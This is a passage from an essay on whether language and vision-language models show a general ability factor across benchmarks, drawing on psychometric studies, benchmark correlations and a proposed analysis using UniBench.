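A cleaner test would use an unusual benchmark that developers had not prepared for. If the general factor predicted scores on it, that would support the deep explanation. ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a test, but its first scores were all so low that there were almost no differences between models to predict. By the time scores varied more, developers had seen the format.

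### What a factor says about one model

The main limit of this method, which better data would not remove, is that a factor describes how models differ from one another and doesn't measure how able any of them is. Halving the scores of all 591 of Ilić and Gignac's models on every test would leave every correlation the same. Researchers have reported general factors even in dogs, orangutans and deer. A thousand identical copies of a machine that could do anything a person can would show no factor, because there would be no differences to correlate.

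Gignac and a colleague had earlier proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should mean this pattern of correlations, at whatever level of ability. In the study with Ilić, he uses "artificial general ability" instead, partly because the tests were narrow and partly because the models might have been showing what they had learned from training more than an ability to handle new problems. This was sensible, since most people who ask whether AGI has arrived are asking about one system's abilities. The ten-domain definition of AGI, which comes from the same branch of psychology, does address that question.

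A strong common factor justifies summarising a model's results in one number, and it lets a buyer who knows a model's scores on some benchmarks make a reasonable guess about its scores on similar ones. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 within a category. Guesses about an unfamiliar kind of task are riskier.

### Would CLIP-type models show a factor?

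Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of CLIP-type models. The nearest equivalent is *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), by Tiong, Zhao and colleagues. They fine-tuned copies of four models that write text about pictures, including LLaVA, each on one of 23 tasks, and tested every copy on 29 tasks. One factor dominated, which mostly reflected skill at writing captions and answering questions about pictures, and six weaker factors remained after they removed it. But because the scores came from fine-tuned copies of four models, the factors mainly show which kinds of training help with which tests.

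Studies of other chat models that accept pictures suggest that visual abilities correlate less reliably than verbal ones. In *DatBench* (2026), which compares 26 models, mathematics correlated at 0.76 with general questions about pictures and at −0.19 with spatial reasoning. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.75 between tasks of the same type and 0.53 between types, and warns that 18 models are too few to rank individual pairs.

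To test for a common factor in CLIP's case, a researcher would need scores for several dozen models on the same benchmarks with the same prompts. UniBench, which covers 59 models and 53 benchmarks, would be a natural place to start. She would have to correct the scores for guessing and drop the benchmarks on which nearly every model guesses, because noise doesn't correlate with anything. She would also need each model's release date, size and training data, to remove their effects and to avoid counting ten models trained on the same LAION pictures as ten independent cases.

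The common factor would probably be strong among tests of naming objects and weaker across the whole collection, since scores on about a third of UniBench's benchmarks barely correlate with scores on ImageNet. A simpler explanation for a strong factor than general intelligence is that it might measure only how well each model matches pictures to texts.
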